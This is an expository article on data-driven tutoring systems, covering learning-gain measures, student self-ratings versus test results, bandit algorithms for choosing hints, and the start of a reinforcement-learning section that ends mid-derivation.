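# Tutoring systems optimized for measured learning gains

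## Tutoring systems and the measurement of learning

An intelligent tutoring system is software that teaches one student at a time and adapts its tasks, hints or feedback to that student's work. Researchers have built such systems since the late 1960s, for subjects ranging from high-school algebra to aircraft electronics repair. People wrote the teaching rules for most of these systems by hand. A smaller group of systems derives part of its rules from results. The software tries different hints, explanations or exercises on many students, records how each student then does on a test, and comes to favour the choices that were followed by high scores. This method requires a single number to increase, and someone has to decide how to compute it from test scores.

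### Tasks, steps and policies

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes tutoring systems as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task, usually a problem that takes a student between several minutes and an hour, and mainly chooses the next task. The inner loop runs once for each step the student enters toward a solution, such as a line of algebra, and provides feedback and hints.

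Tutoring systems implement the inner loop differently. Andes, a physics tutor, immediately colours each step green or red and gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor also gives a hint after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits an answer. Sherlock, which trains technicians on avionic equipment, interrupts only when a step would seriously harm the equipment or the student.

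Each of these arrangements is a policy, a rule for choosing a teaching action based on the available information about the student. The developers of the Algebra Cognitive Tutor could have set the threshold at one wrong step, or at three. To make such a choice from data, an algorithm needs a reward, which is a number to maximize. Whether the student gets the next step right is a poor reward for a hint, because a hint that contains the answer would earn it nearly every time. *Reinforcement Learning for Education*, an overview of the field by Singla, Rafferty and colleagues (2021), describes the same difficulty as a conflict between helping the student finish the current task quickly and improving the student's performance on future tasks.

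Tutoring systems of this kind mostly use bandit algorithms or reinforcement learning. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and shifts towards those that have worked well. It doesn't plan ahead, so it suits a single choice, such as which of four explanations to show. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards that follow a series of decisions to learn a policy for making them. A tutoring system needs it when an early choice changes which later choices will work.

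### Instruction as a decision problem

In 1960 Ronald Howard published one of the founding books on Markov decision processes, which can be used to compute a teaching policy. The same year, he suggested in a two-page article that computers could fit the sequence of instruction to each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood developed this idea in a 1962 dissertation, *A Decision Structure for Teaching Machines*, which contains what seems to be the first trial of a computed teaching policy on real students. Smallwood also offered preliminary evidence that the policy changed as the machine gathered more data.

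A Markov decision process describes a situation that unfolds in steps. At each step the situation is in some state *s*, and a decision maker takes an action *a*. The situation then moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the decision maker receives a reward *r*. The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever route led there. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy over *H* steps is the one that maximizes the expected total reward,

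$$E[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\,].$$

Someone who knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can calculate the best policy. Reinforcement learning addresses the case where nobody knows them and the algorithm has to work from data.

Richard Atkinson, a psychologist at Stanford, applied this way of thinking to the study of teaching. In *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (1972), he listed four things that one must specify before deriving an optimal teaching strategy. They correspond to the parts of a Markov decision process as follows.

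| Atkinson's ingredient | Part of the decision process | Example in a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the learning process | States and transition probabilities | How likely a worked example is to move a student from not knowing a rule to knowing it |
| The admissible instructional actions | Actions | Show a hint, ask a question, say nothing |
| The instructional objectives | The outcomes that earn reward | The student solves new problems unaided |
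| A scale for costs and payoffs | The size of the reward | Points on a test, less a charge for time spent |

As a toy case, suppose a course has twenty skills, and a student either has or has not learned each of them. One practice item teaches an unlearned fractions skill with probability 0.3 and an unlearned long-division skill with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 whenever the student learns a skill and −1 whenever the student forgets one, so the total reward equals the number of skills the student has at the end minus the number at the start. If the student never forgets, the best policy is to practise whichever unlearned skill has the highest chance of being learned next.

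A tutoring system can't directly observe what a student knows. A correct answer may be a guess and a wrong one a slip, so the system has to estimate from the answers how likely it is that the student has each skill. Mathematicians call the problem of choosing what to teach under this uncertainty a partially observable Markov decision process. The theory of these processes grew partly out of research on teaching. Edward Sondik, Smallwood's doctoral student, credited Smallwood's results on teaching strategies with prompting his 1971 dissertation on the general case. Hidden knowledge also makes it hard to reward learning itself. A common rule in tutoring software moves a student on once the estimated probability of mastery passes 95%. A policy rewarded each time an estimate passes that threshold can differ a good deal from one rewarded for each skill the student has learned, but the software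 has only the estimate. Singla and colleagues list hidden knowledge, along with delayed and noisy outcome measures, among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in education.

Atkinson gave most of his attention to models of learning, but one of his examples turns on the choice of objective. A school has a fixed number of hours on a computer reading program to divide among the children of a first-grade class. His model predicts a child's end-of-year reading score from the time *t* that the child spends on the program:

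$$P(t) = \alpha - \beta e^{-\gamma t}.$$

Here *α* is the highest level the child would reach, *α* − *β* is the level with no time on the program, and *γ* is the child's rate of progress. All three are estimated from the child's first hour at the terminal. An extra minute adds roughly *βγe*<sup>−*γt*</sup> to the score, so the school maximizes the class average by giving each next minute to the child who would gain the most from it. Atkinson computed the best allocation under four objectives and compared each with giving every child equal time.

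| Objective | Class average | Spread between children |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class average | up 15% | up about 15% |
| Smallest differences between children | down | down 12% |
| Most children at grade level | down | down 10% |
| Highest average, with a spread no larger than without the program | up 8% | down 6% |

These are predictions from the model, and no school had yet tried the allocations. The children, the program and the hours are the same in every row, so the best policy changes only because the definition of success changes. Maximizing the average meant letting the fast learners pull far ahead of the slow ones. Atkinson preferred the last objective and concluded that one should compare several objectives before choosing one. Different objectives can also lead to disagreement about single steps. VanLehn reports that instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which of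 Sherlock's troubleshooting steps were correct, because the bases valued a technician's time and spare parts differently.

### Pre-tests, post-tests and gains

Researchers cannot observe knowledge directly, so they sample it with tests. Students take a pre-test before instruction and a post-test after it. They take the post-test without the tutor's help unless the researchers report otherwise. The learning gain is the post-test score minus the pre-test score.

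Raw gains are awkward to compare. A student who begins at 80 out of 100 can gain 20 points at most, while one who begins at 40 has 60 points available. The physicist Richard Hake, comparing introductory courses whose students began at very different levels, proposed in 1998 to divide the gain by the largest gain still possible. The result is the normalized learning gain:

$$g = \frac{\text{post-test} - \text{pre-test}}{100 - \text{pre-test}}$$

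A student who goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has a normalized gain of 30/60, or 0.5. A student who goes from 80 to 90 has a raw gain a third as large but the same normalized gain, 10/20, because both students gained half the points they were missing. In Hake's data the measure separated styles of teaching well: all the lecture-based courses fell below 0.3, most courses with active student work fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and none exceeded 0.7. Hake trusted the measure mainly because he found no correlation between a course's normalized gain and its pre-test average.

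Later data cast doubt on that last finding. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, used the scores of 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 American institutions and concluded that normalized gain favours groups with high pre-test scores. They compared it with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a move from 40 to 70 gives a *d* of 1.5 and a move from 80 to 90 gives a *d* of 0.5, although the normalized gains are equal. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Nissen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Willoughby and Metz in which men gained more than women on normalized gain but on no other measure. Cohen's *d* also has a limitation, because it assumes that scores are normally distributed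 with equal spread before and after, which is not the case when they cluster near the top or bottom of the scale.

A system choosing a hint for a single student will pick the same one whether its reward is raw post-test score, gain or normalized gain. If the student scored 40 on the pre-test, gain subtracts 40 from every possible post-test score and normalized gain then divides by 60, which leaves the ranking of hints unchanged. The measures can disagree when one choice has to serve several students. Suppose hint A raises students who start at 40 by 12 points and students who start at 80 by 2, while hint B raises both groups by 6. If the groups are the same size, A has the higher average raw gain, 7 points against 6, but B has the higher average normalized gain, 0.2 (from 0.1 and 0.3) against 0.15 (from 0.2 and 0.1). In normalized gain, a point gained by the stronger student counts three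 times as much as a point gained by the weaker one, and an algorithm rewarded for normalized gain will choose hints using that weighting. Although using normalized gain as the reward looks like a technical adjustment, it is a decision about whom to help, like the choice among Atkinson's four objectives.

No formula can correct for a test's ceiling, its highest possible score. If two explanations both bring a student to 100, the scores are the same even if one explanation taught much more. Dividing by the points a student has left to gain also magnifies chance differences near the ceiling. Five points of luck on the post-test change the normalized gain by 0.08 for a student with a pre-test score of 40, but by 1.0 for a student with a pre-test score of 95. A student who slips from 95 to 85 has a normalized gain of −2, and the formula divides by zero for a student with a perfect pre-test. Marx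 and Cummings proposed a variant, normalized change, that ranges from −1 to 1 and avoids these cases.

Averaging adds a smaller ambiguity, because a class's normalized gain can be calculated from the class averages or as the average of the students' individual gains. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), a guide for physics teachers, lists both methods as standard. In a class of two where one student goes from 40 to 70 and the other stays at 90, the average of the individual gains is 0.25, while the class averages go from 65 to 80, a gain of 0.43. Hake reported that the two figures are within 5% of each other in almost all real classes, but an algorithm that updates after each student has to use individual gains, where the extreme values occur.

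Some psychometricians would rather drop gain scores altogether. In a classic critique, Cronbach and Furby pointed out that the errors in a student's two scores are linked, and advised researchers who ask about gains to frame their questions in other ways. This link matters because a student who guessed badly on the pre-test will tend to show a gain even without teaching. Randomized comparisons reduce the problem because lucky and unlucky pre-test scores are then spread about equally across the groups.

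### Felt learning and measured learning

If students could accurately report how much they had learned, other measures of learning would be unnecessary. Their ratings are easy to collect and available immediately. The best-known evidence against using them comes from *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), which reports an experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard.

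In the twelfth week of each course, the researchers randomly split the students between two rooms for consecutive classes on static equilibrium and fluids. One room had an active class and the other a lecture, then the rooms swapped formats for the second topic. Both formats used the same slides, handouts and worked solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the sample problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked round to help, and then received the same solution. Each class ended with a short survey that included the statement "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", followed by a test of twelve multiple-choice questions. A member of the team wrote the tests from the learning objectives alone, without access to the slides.

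Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The pattern held for both topics. An algorithm choosing between the two formats to maximize survey ratings would have chosen the lecture, even though students learned less from it.

Deslauriers and colleagues trace much of the gap between felt and measured learning to fluency, or how smoothly a lesson goes. Students who agreed that the instructor taught effectively reported 0.51 standard deviations more felt learning, and once the statistical model included that judgement, class format no longer predicted felt learning. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students take struggling with a problem as a sign that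 they are failing to learn. Those with more prior knowledge of physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately, but this doesn't help a tutor, since its users are mostly novices.

Each format in the experiment lasted only one class, and the tests did not count towards grades. Students took the tests minutes after the class, so the experiment did not measure what they remembered in the following weeks. The ratings may also have been a first reaction. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall course evaluations went up in all the Harvard courses that had moved to active learning.

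Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used nearly the same design as the Harvard study, and took their survey items from it. They tested 146 second-year medical students at Baylor College of Medicine, with sessions on hypertension and on reading electrocardiograms. As in the Harvard study, students scored higher after the interactive session, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.47). But they also felt they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations, whereas the Harvard students felt they had learned less by the same amount. Differences in the set-up may explain this. The medical students had already spent a year with team-based classes, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, which is much less of a struggle than attempting unfamiliar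 physics problems in a group.

In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021), 67.5% of students in classes with much group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, against 77% in lecture-based classes. These are survey results, and students were not randomly assigned to the classes. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to an activity-based or a conventional workshop. In the 39 questionnaires collected, knowledge and confidence were higher after the activity-based workshop, but satisfaction was not.

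The Baylor trial is good evidence that higher ratings need not mean less learning, though the Harvard result is sometimes described as if they did. Ratings are still an unreliable reward, because an algorithm trained on them would have picked the better format in the Baylor trial and the worse one at Harvard, and its designers could not have told from the ratings alone which case they were in.

Atkinson had already warned against leaving instruction to the learner's own judgement, partly because of the results of his vocabulary experiment. Students who chose which words to study remembered fewer a week later than students whose words were chosen using a learning model. He still wanted to use the learner's judgement as "one of several items of information". In a decision process, a student's report that an explanation was confusing can be part of the state, which the tutor uses to choose what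 to do next, while the reward still comes from the test.

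## Choosing hints and explanations with bandits

Suppose a tutor has two explanations of the same algebra problem and nobody knows which works better. In an ordinary experiment, researchers would show each explanation to half of the students until the difference was clear, so half of the students would read the worse one. A bandit algorithm starts the same way but shows the better-performing explanation more often as results come in. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them with unknown payouts has to spend coins on worse machines to find out which pays best.

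A tutor that settles on an explanation early may choose one that did well with its first few readers only by chance, but while it keeps testing, it teaches some students badly. Bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they balance trying out options (exploration) against using the option that looks best so far (exploitation).

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a common choice in tutoring systems. For each explanation it keeps a probability distribution over the unknown success rate *p*, here the share of students who would answer the next question correctly after reading it. When every result is simply right or wrong, the convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*α*, *β*), whose density is proportional to

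$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

and whose mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). Beta(1, 1) is flat: every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which suits an explanation that nobody has read yet. Each correct answer then adds 1 to *α*, and each wrong answer adds 1 to *β*.

Suppose 20 students have read explanation A and 12 of them answered the next question correctly, while 20 have read explanation B and 15 answered correctly. A's distribution is Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59, and B's is Beta(16, 6), with a mean of 0.73. When the next student needs help, the algorithm draws one random number from each distribution and shows the explanation with the higher number. If it draws 0.66 for A and 0.62 for B, the student reads A, even though B has the better record. If the student then gets the next question wrong, A's distribution becomes Beta(13, 10), with a mean of 0.57. B's distribution stays the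 same because the student didn't read B.

With 12 and 15 successes out of 20, a draw from A beats a draw from B 16% of the time, which is also the probability, given the data and the flat starting point, that A is the better explanation. In Thompson sampling, an option's chance of being shown always equals its current chance of being the best. After the wrong answer, A's share drops to 12%. If A is worse, its share will keep shrinking, but if A only had bad luck, it will still be shown to enough readers for its average to recover. A rule that always showed the explanation with the higher average would show only B until B's average fell below A's, even though there is about one chance in six that A is better.

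### Ratings as the reward

Thompson sampling works the same way whatever counts as a success. If success means that a reader liked the explanation, it will find the best-liked explanation as readily as it would find the one followed by the most correct answers.

*AXIS* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2016) used a bandit of this kind with learners' opinions as the reward, and learners also wrote the explanations. The study recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to solve four problems from ASSISTments, a platform teachers use to set mathematics homework. After answering, each participant saw the correct answer, then an explanation from the system's pool, a prompt to write one, or both. The pool began empty, so the earliest participants saw only the prompt. The system accepted a new explanation if it was longer than 60 characters and its writer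 claimed above-average knowledge of that kind of problem and rated its chance of helping someone else above 6 on a ten-point scale. Participants wrote between 60 and 72 explanations per problem, and 9 to 12 of these passed.

Readers rated each explanation from 1 to 10 for how much it helped them learn, and that rating was the reward. A rating of 7 counted as seven successes and three failures. A new explanation started at Beta(19, 1), as if two earlier readers had given it a 9 and a 10, which made the algorithm likely to try it early. Two ratings of 5 would take it to Beta(29, 11) and lower its expected rating from 9.5 to 7.25. Each rating narrows the distribution as much as ten right or wrong answers would, so the algorithm's uncertainty shrinks quickly.

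Williams and colleagues then measured learning in an experiment with 524 new participants. Each participant worked through the same four problems, and for each problem the researchers randomly gave them the answer alone, an explanation from the pool, an explanation that the filter had rejected, or one written by an instructional designer at ASSISTments. Participants then solved twelve problems without feedback. Four had the same structure as the originals with new numbers, and eight covered the same topics but went beyond the originals. To score the bandit, the researchers weighted each pooled explanation by the probability that the algorithm would have shown it after its 150th learner.

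Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points between the original problems and the test among people who saw the bandit's explanations, compared with 2.7 points among people who saw only answers and 2 among people who saw rejected explanations. The bandit's explanations also raised success on the transfer problems by 9 to 12 points, and they did not differ significantly from the designer's on any test. In this experiment, people both learned more from the bandit's explanations than from the rejected ones and rated them higher, 6.83 against 6.03.

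That agreement is weaker support for rewarding ratings than it looks. The rejected explanations had failed the filter before any reader could rate them, and many were probably short or written by people who said they didn't know the material. The comparison therefore tests the filter and the bandit together, and doesn't show what happens when an algorithm has to choose between two competent explanations and readers prefer the one that teaches less. Participants also took the test in the same sitting, and each explanation had only about 30 readers, too few to check whether ratings and test results agreed for individual explanations.

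Williams and colleagues used ratings for practical reasons. A rating is available immediately, has ten levels instead of the two for a right or wrong answer, and concerns the explanation itself, while the next answer also depends on the student and the next question. The researchers also acknowledged the drawback, citing research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it. The Harvard physics students who felt they had learned more from the lecture made a similar mistake. For later versions, Williams and colleagues suggested using quiz results as the reward.

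### Later answers as the reward

Comparing explanations by quiz results takes far more data. If explanation A leads 60% of students to a correct answer and B leads 65%, an ordinary experiment needs roughly 1,500 students per explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few homework problems reach that many students.

In *Automatic Interpretable Personalized Learning*, Prihar, Haim and colleagues (2022) tested a bandit on the ASSISTments platform from early November 2021 to early January 2022. Students can ask for help with a problem, and many problems have several hints or explanations written by different teachers. Each time a student started such a problem, the software randomly assigned either Thompson sampling or a random pick to choose the help. The reward was 1 if the student got the next graded problem in the assignment right on the first attempt, and 0 if the student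 got it wrong or didn't finish it. About 18% of requests had no graded problem after them, so they produced no reward value.

Thompson sampling had an average reward of 0.334 over 41,306 requests, compared with 0.331 over 40,878 requests for random choice. The difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Prihar and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of data. The bandit had to choose help for 2,923 different problems and showed each hint or explanation only 6.5 times on average. Students asked for help on about one problem in six, the random rule handled half of those requests, and a fifth of the rest produced no reward data, so in a class of 25, only one or two students would give the bandit usable data on a given problem. The data also arrived in clusters, because a whole class tends to do an assignment in the same few days, and the algorithm updated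 only overnight. Data from one class may not apply to another, since a hint that fits one teacher's way of presenting fractions may confuse another teacher's students.

When data on each hint are scarce, a bandit can pool results across similar hints. Prihar and colleagues designed a variant of Thompson sampling that uses a decision tree to sort hints by features such as length or the use of a video, so that results for one long explanation also inform the choice of others. They tested it only in simulation, by drawing records at random from the logs of an earlier trial. When the same students and problems could recur throughout the simulation, the variant reached a success rate of 39.0%, against 35.5% for plain Thompson sampling and 33.8% for random choice. With new students each day, its advantage over plain Thompson sampling disappeared (35.6% against 35.7%), and with new problems each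 day it was 0.2 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from fitting the particular records in the data. Plain Thompson sampling also beat random choice by nearly 2 points in the simulations, several times its lead with live students.

With enough data, choosing help by its past results works, at least as measured during practice. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, studied six science courses on the website of the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit that offers free school materials. After a wrong answer, the software shows the student one piece of help and asks them to try again. For several months the researchers had the software choose the help at random, and they collected results from about a million students. They looked at the 10,210 questions for which every piece of help had at least 100 results.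 The table gives the results for one biology question about proteins in cell membranes.

| Help shown after a wrong answer | Students | Right on second try | Ability estimate at end of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 872 | 31.3% | −0.167 |
| Hint: "mono-" means single | 986 | 69.3% | 0.195 |
| Hint: "integral" means essential | 940 | 25.5% | −0.219 |
| Definitions of words in the question | 936 | 25.9% | −0.228 |
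| Paragraph from the lesson | 940 | 77.4% | 0.088 |

The ability estimate summarizes the student's first answers to all the questions in the session, not just this one. Two pieces of help, both written by experts, did no better than showing nothing. Students did best on the second try after seeing the paragraph, but their ability estimates were highest after the hint about "mono-". The hint's lead is uncertain because each ability figure has a margin of error of about 0.12, even though it is based on more than 900 students.

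Ability was closer to what the course designers wanted, but it was much harder to learn from. The pieces of help for a question differed significantly in their effect on the second try for 70.5% of questions, and in their effect on ability for only 11%. Schmucker and colleagues combined the two measures into one reward,

$$R = 0.4 \times \text{second try correct} + 0.6 \times \text{ability},$$

and used it only where the data could support it. For each question the algorithm finds the help with the highest combined reward and the help with the best second-try rate, then runs a significance test between them on the combined reward. If the test finds no clear difference, the second-try rate decides. In the biology example the hint has the higher combined reward, 0.394 against 0.363, but the gap is far too small to pass such a test, so by this rule students would get the paragraph.

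The researchers then compared the chosen help with random help in over 166,000 live practice sessions. In biology, second-try success rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which the student reached the target of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. All six courses improved on every measure. Some of the second-try gain has little to do with learning, since the algorithm chose to reveal the first letter for about a third of the typed-answer biology questions and to remove a wrong option for over a quarter of the multiple-choice questions. The ability estimate is less affected by this because it counts only first attempts, and it also rose, from 0.866 to 1.013. All of the measures were taken within the practice session.

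Besides the amount of data, ASSISTments and CK-12 differed in their rewards and in the range of help they offered. The ASSISTments reward came from a different problem, which the hint might not have been relevant to, while the CK-12 reward depended partly on the same question that the help was about. Teachers had also written or checked all the ASSISTments material, so the options may have been similar in quality. The random help at CK-12 included showing nothing and some hints that were worse than showing nothing, which made the best option easier to pick out.

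### Progress as the reward

A correct next answer is a usable reward for choosing between explanations but a bad one for choosing between exercises, because the algorithm would soon settle on the easiest exercise. ZPDES, an algorithm by Benjamin Clément, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, chooses exercises and uses learning progress as its reward. Suppose progress is a child's success rate over the last four attempts at a type of exercise, minus the rate over the previous four. If the child goes from one right answer in four to three in four, the reward is 0.5. If the child gets everything right both times, or everything wrong both times, the reward is 0. The algorithm therefore becomes less likely to choose exercises that are much too easy or much too hard.

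This reward changes as the child learns, which ordinary Thompson sampling isn't designed to handle. An exercise type that produced large gains last week produces none once the child has mastered it, but an algorithm that weighs all past results equally would keep choosing it. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013) describes an algorithm that tracks how much progress each activity is currently producing. A human expert also limits exploration by defining a zone of suitable exercises, which moves as the student's results improve, so that the algorithm doesn't discourage a beginner with an exercise that is far too hard. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone.

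Progress is a noisier signal than success because it is the difference between two averages of only a few attempts each. With four attempts in each average, a child who gets half the answers right and isn't improving will typically show measured progress of about 0.35 up or down. Algorithms can reduce the noise by averaging over more attempts, but then they take longer to detect mastery.

De Kerpel, Thuy and Benoit (2026), in *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems*, measure progress with a statistical estimate of skill. They use Thompson sampling to choose exercises, and the reward is the change in a learner's estimated skill from before an exercise to after it. On data from an online mathematics platform, their method recommended exercises associated with larger improvements. These improvements were measured with the same kind of estimate that the algorithm is built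 to increase, so a test from outside the system would be a stronger check. Like other bandits, neither this method nor ZPDES plans several exercises ahead.

### Best on average or best for each student

The bandits that choose between explanations look, in their basic form, for a single winner per problem. The winner can be wrong for many students. Suppose that the two explanations lead to these success rates:

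| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 70% | 50% |
| Advanced students | 60% | 90% |
| Average, if the groups are equally large | 65% | 70% |

An ordinary bandit will settle on B, and beginners will do 20 points worse than they could have. A contextual bandit uses information about the student to choose. Here it would learn to show A to beginners and B to advanced students, for an average of 80%. MathBot, by Cai and colleagues, also aims to adapt to the student. *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (Condor and Pardos, 2024) describes it as a bandit-based chatbot that explains mathematical concepts, sets practice questions and personalizes its feedback.

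Personalizing helps only when the best option differs between groups, as it does in the table. If B were better by 2 points for beginners and by 30 for advanced students, showing everyone B would still be best. The best option does seem to differ between groups in some cases. Prihar and colleagues cite an earlier randomized experiment in ASSISTments in which students with high prior knowledge learned more from a complete explanation of their mistake, while students with low prior knowledge learned more from the same help in smaller pieces.

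Such flips seem to be rare among hints, though. Schmucker and colleagues searched for them in data from 420,000 CK-12 students. For each of about 7,500 pieces of help, they used each student's ability estimate, response times, past results and other features to predict who would do better with that piece than with the one that was best on average for the question. Giving those students the alternative significantly improved second-try success for three pieces of help and the ability estimate for one. The effects of help varied between students, but hardly ever enough to change which help was best. Schmucker and colleagues add that most of the CK-12 questions test recall, and that flips may be more common where questions demand deeper understanding. Several hundred readers per hint may also be too few to detect a small flip, and a real tutor would have to detect it from the same sort of data.

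*A Bandit You Can Trust* (Prihar, Sales and Heffernan, 2023) reports a live trial of a contextual bandit in ASSISTments, which also found no clear benefit. For each mathematical skill, the bandit chose between five videos using the student's past accuracy, speed and requests for help, along with features of the problem and the videos. The reward was again a correct answer on the next problem. Between October and December 2022, 3,602 students made 6,035 requests for a video, and the software randomly assigned half to the bandit and half to random choice. According to the abstract, the bandit "slightly increased" learning, but its results did not differ significantly from random choice. The bandit made fewer than 3,000 recommendations across 217 skills, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

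Contextual bandits need more data than ordinary ones because they learn which explanations work for which students. Splitting students into two groups halves the data for each choice, and every further feature adds more to estimate. Singla and colleagues point to research on how the choice of features affects what students gain from personalization. In *Expert Features for a Student Support Recommendation Contextual Bandit Algorithm*, Lee, Siedahmed and Heffernan (2024) propose using subject knowledge to select the features.

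### Significance tests on adaptive data

Besides a good choice for the next student, teachers and researchers usually want to know which explanation is better and by how much, so that they can write better ones. Bandit data are poorly suited to estimating this difference, because the algorithm uses early results to decide which students see which explanation later.

A small example shows the distortion. Suppose students answer correctly half the time after either of two explanations, A and B. A tutor shows each explanation to one student, then gives a third student whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tied. If A's first student fails and B's succeeds, B gets the third student and A's record stays at 0%. If A's first student succeeds and B's fails, A gets the third student, who has only a 50% chance of answering correctly, so A's record falls to 75% on average. An unlucky start is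 therefore less likely to be corrected than a lucky one. Averaged over all possible outcomes, each explanation's observed success rate is 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%.

Over a longer run, the same process can leave one explanation with a short, unlucky record and another with a long, accurate one, so the gap between them looks like a real difference. A standard *t*-test assumes independent observations, which these aren't, so it produces false positives more often than its nominal 5% rate. Schmucker and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Rafferty, Ying and Williams for the finding that bandit algorithms can lead to more false discoveries than conventional randomized experiments.

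Uneven group sizes make a comparison less precise, even without any bias. If 920 students are split evenly between two explanations with success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 percentage points. If a bandit sends 900 of them to one explanation and 20 to the other, the standard error is 11.3 points. If the bandit chose correctly, most students received the better explanation, but the researchers have only an imprecise estimate of how much better it is.

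Neither problem prevents researchers from testing whether the bandit as a whole helps. In both ASSISTments trials, the software randomly assigned requests to the bandit or to random choice, regardless of anyone's results, so comparing the average rewards of the two is fair. But the researchers can't determine directly from the bandit's own records which explanation was best.

One remedy is to keep some of the choices random. This was the main purpose of the algorithm in *A Bandit You Can Trust*. With probability *ε* it picks a video at random, and otherwise it picks the one that its model predicts will do best. Only the random picks train the model, and only they enter the statistical analysis. The algorithm adjusts *ε* as it goes along, by comparing the model's mean squared error on the random picks with its error on the others:

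$$\varepsilon = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{random}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{chosen}}}}$$

Early on, the model's error is much lower on the few random picks it has learned from than on anything else, so *ε* is high. As the two errors converge, *ε* falls towards zero. The algorithm picked at random about 20% of the time over the whole trial, and about 7% of the time by the end. Picking at random less often made the estimates less precise, with confidence intervals about 43% wider than those from the requests that always got a random video.

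From these random picks, which avoid the bias of adaptive choice, Prihar and colleagues report five cases where stronger and weaker students did better with opposite kinds of video. For example, students with high prior accuracy did better after longer videos and videos that showed the speaker's face, while students with low prior accuracy did better after shorter videos and videos that didn't show the face. Each result has a *p*-value below 0.001, which is hard to believe from roughly 600 random picks and is probably due to the method of testing. The researchers refitted their model to 10,000 random resamples of the same data and ran a *t*-test across the 10,000 results. This treats each resample as a new observation, so with enough resamples almost any small difference can become significant. Prihar and colleagues call the patterns correlations, since nobody controlled how the videos differed.

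Schmucker and colleagues avoided adaptive data by first choosing all help at random, then settling on the best choices. This keeps the estimate for each piece of help unbiased. The winner's estimate still tends to be too high, because the highest of several noisy averages is often a lucky one. They therefore picked winners using 80% of the sessions and measured them on the other 20%. But students in the biology course got randomly chosen help for more than four months, including hints that were worse than no help. CK-12 also keeps adding questions and hints, and each would need its own period of random assignment. For that reason, Schmucker and colleagues plan to move to algorithms that adapt while in use, and to accept the statistical complications.

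Other proposals limit how strongly the algorithm can favour the option that looks best. *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments* re-runs 22 past ASSISTments experiments in simulation, once with Thompson sampling and once with each of three adversarial bandits. An adversarial bandit doesn't assume that each option has a fixed success rate, so it has to keep spreading students across the options. The paper recommends such algorithms to researchers who mainly want a conclusion that generalizes but would also like to give some of their students the better option during the experiment. It also argues that they can sometimes measure effects better than an even split does, because they can assign more students to an option with highly variable results, which needs more students for an equally precise estimate.

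## Choosing sequences of teaching steps with reinforcement learning

A bandit algorithm credits each hint or exercise only with its immediate result. This is enough when one choice doesn't affect the next, but in a long tutoring session it usually does. For example, a student who hasn't been told what kinetic energy is can only guess at a question about it. If answering questions raises the test score, the explanation is worth giving because it prepares the student for the question. Reinforcement learning can learn this because it values each step partly by the state it leaves the student in.

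### One Bellman update

Suppose a student is either unfamiliar or familiar with a physics principle, and that familiar students stay familiar. At each step the tutor can tell the student the next piece of a solution or elicit it with a question. Answering a question adds an average of 10 points to a familiar student's later test score and 2 points to an unfamiliar student's. Telling adds no points directly, but it is more likely to make an unfamiliar student familiar. In the logs of earlier sessions, the tutor told an unfamiliar student something 100 times, and 60 times the student was familiar with the principle at the next step. Questions to unfamiliar students had this effect only 10 times in 100.

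| Student | Action | Points added directly | Chance of being familiar at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Tell | 0 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar | Elicit | 2 | 0.1 |
| Familiar | Tell | 0 | 1 |
| Familiar | Elicit | 10 | 1 |

A contextual bandit that knew the student's state would always elicit, because eliciting adds more points in both states. To look further ahead, the tutor needs the value *V*(*s*) of each state, which is the total reward it can still expect from a student in that state if it chooses well from then on:

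$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

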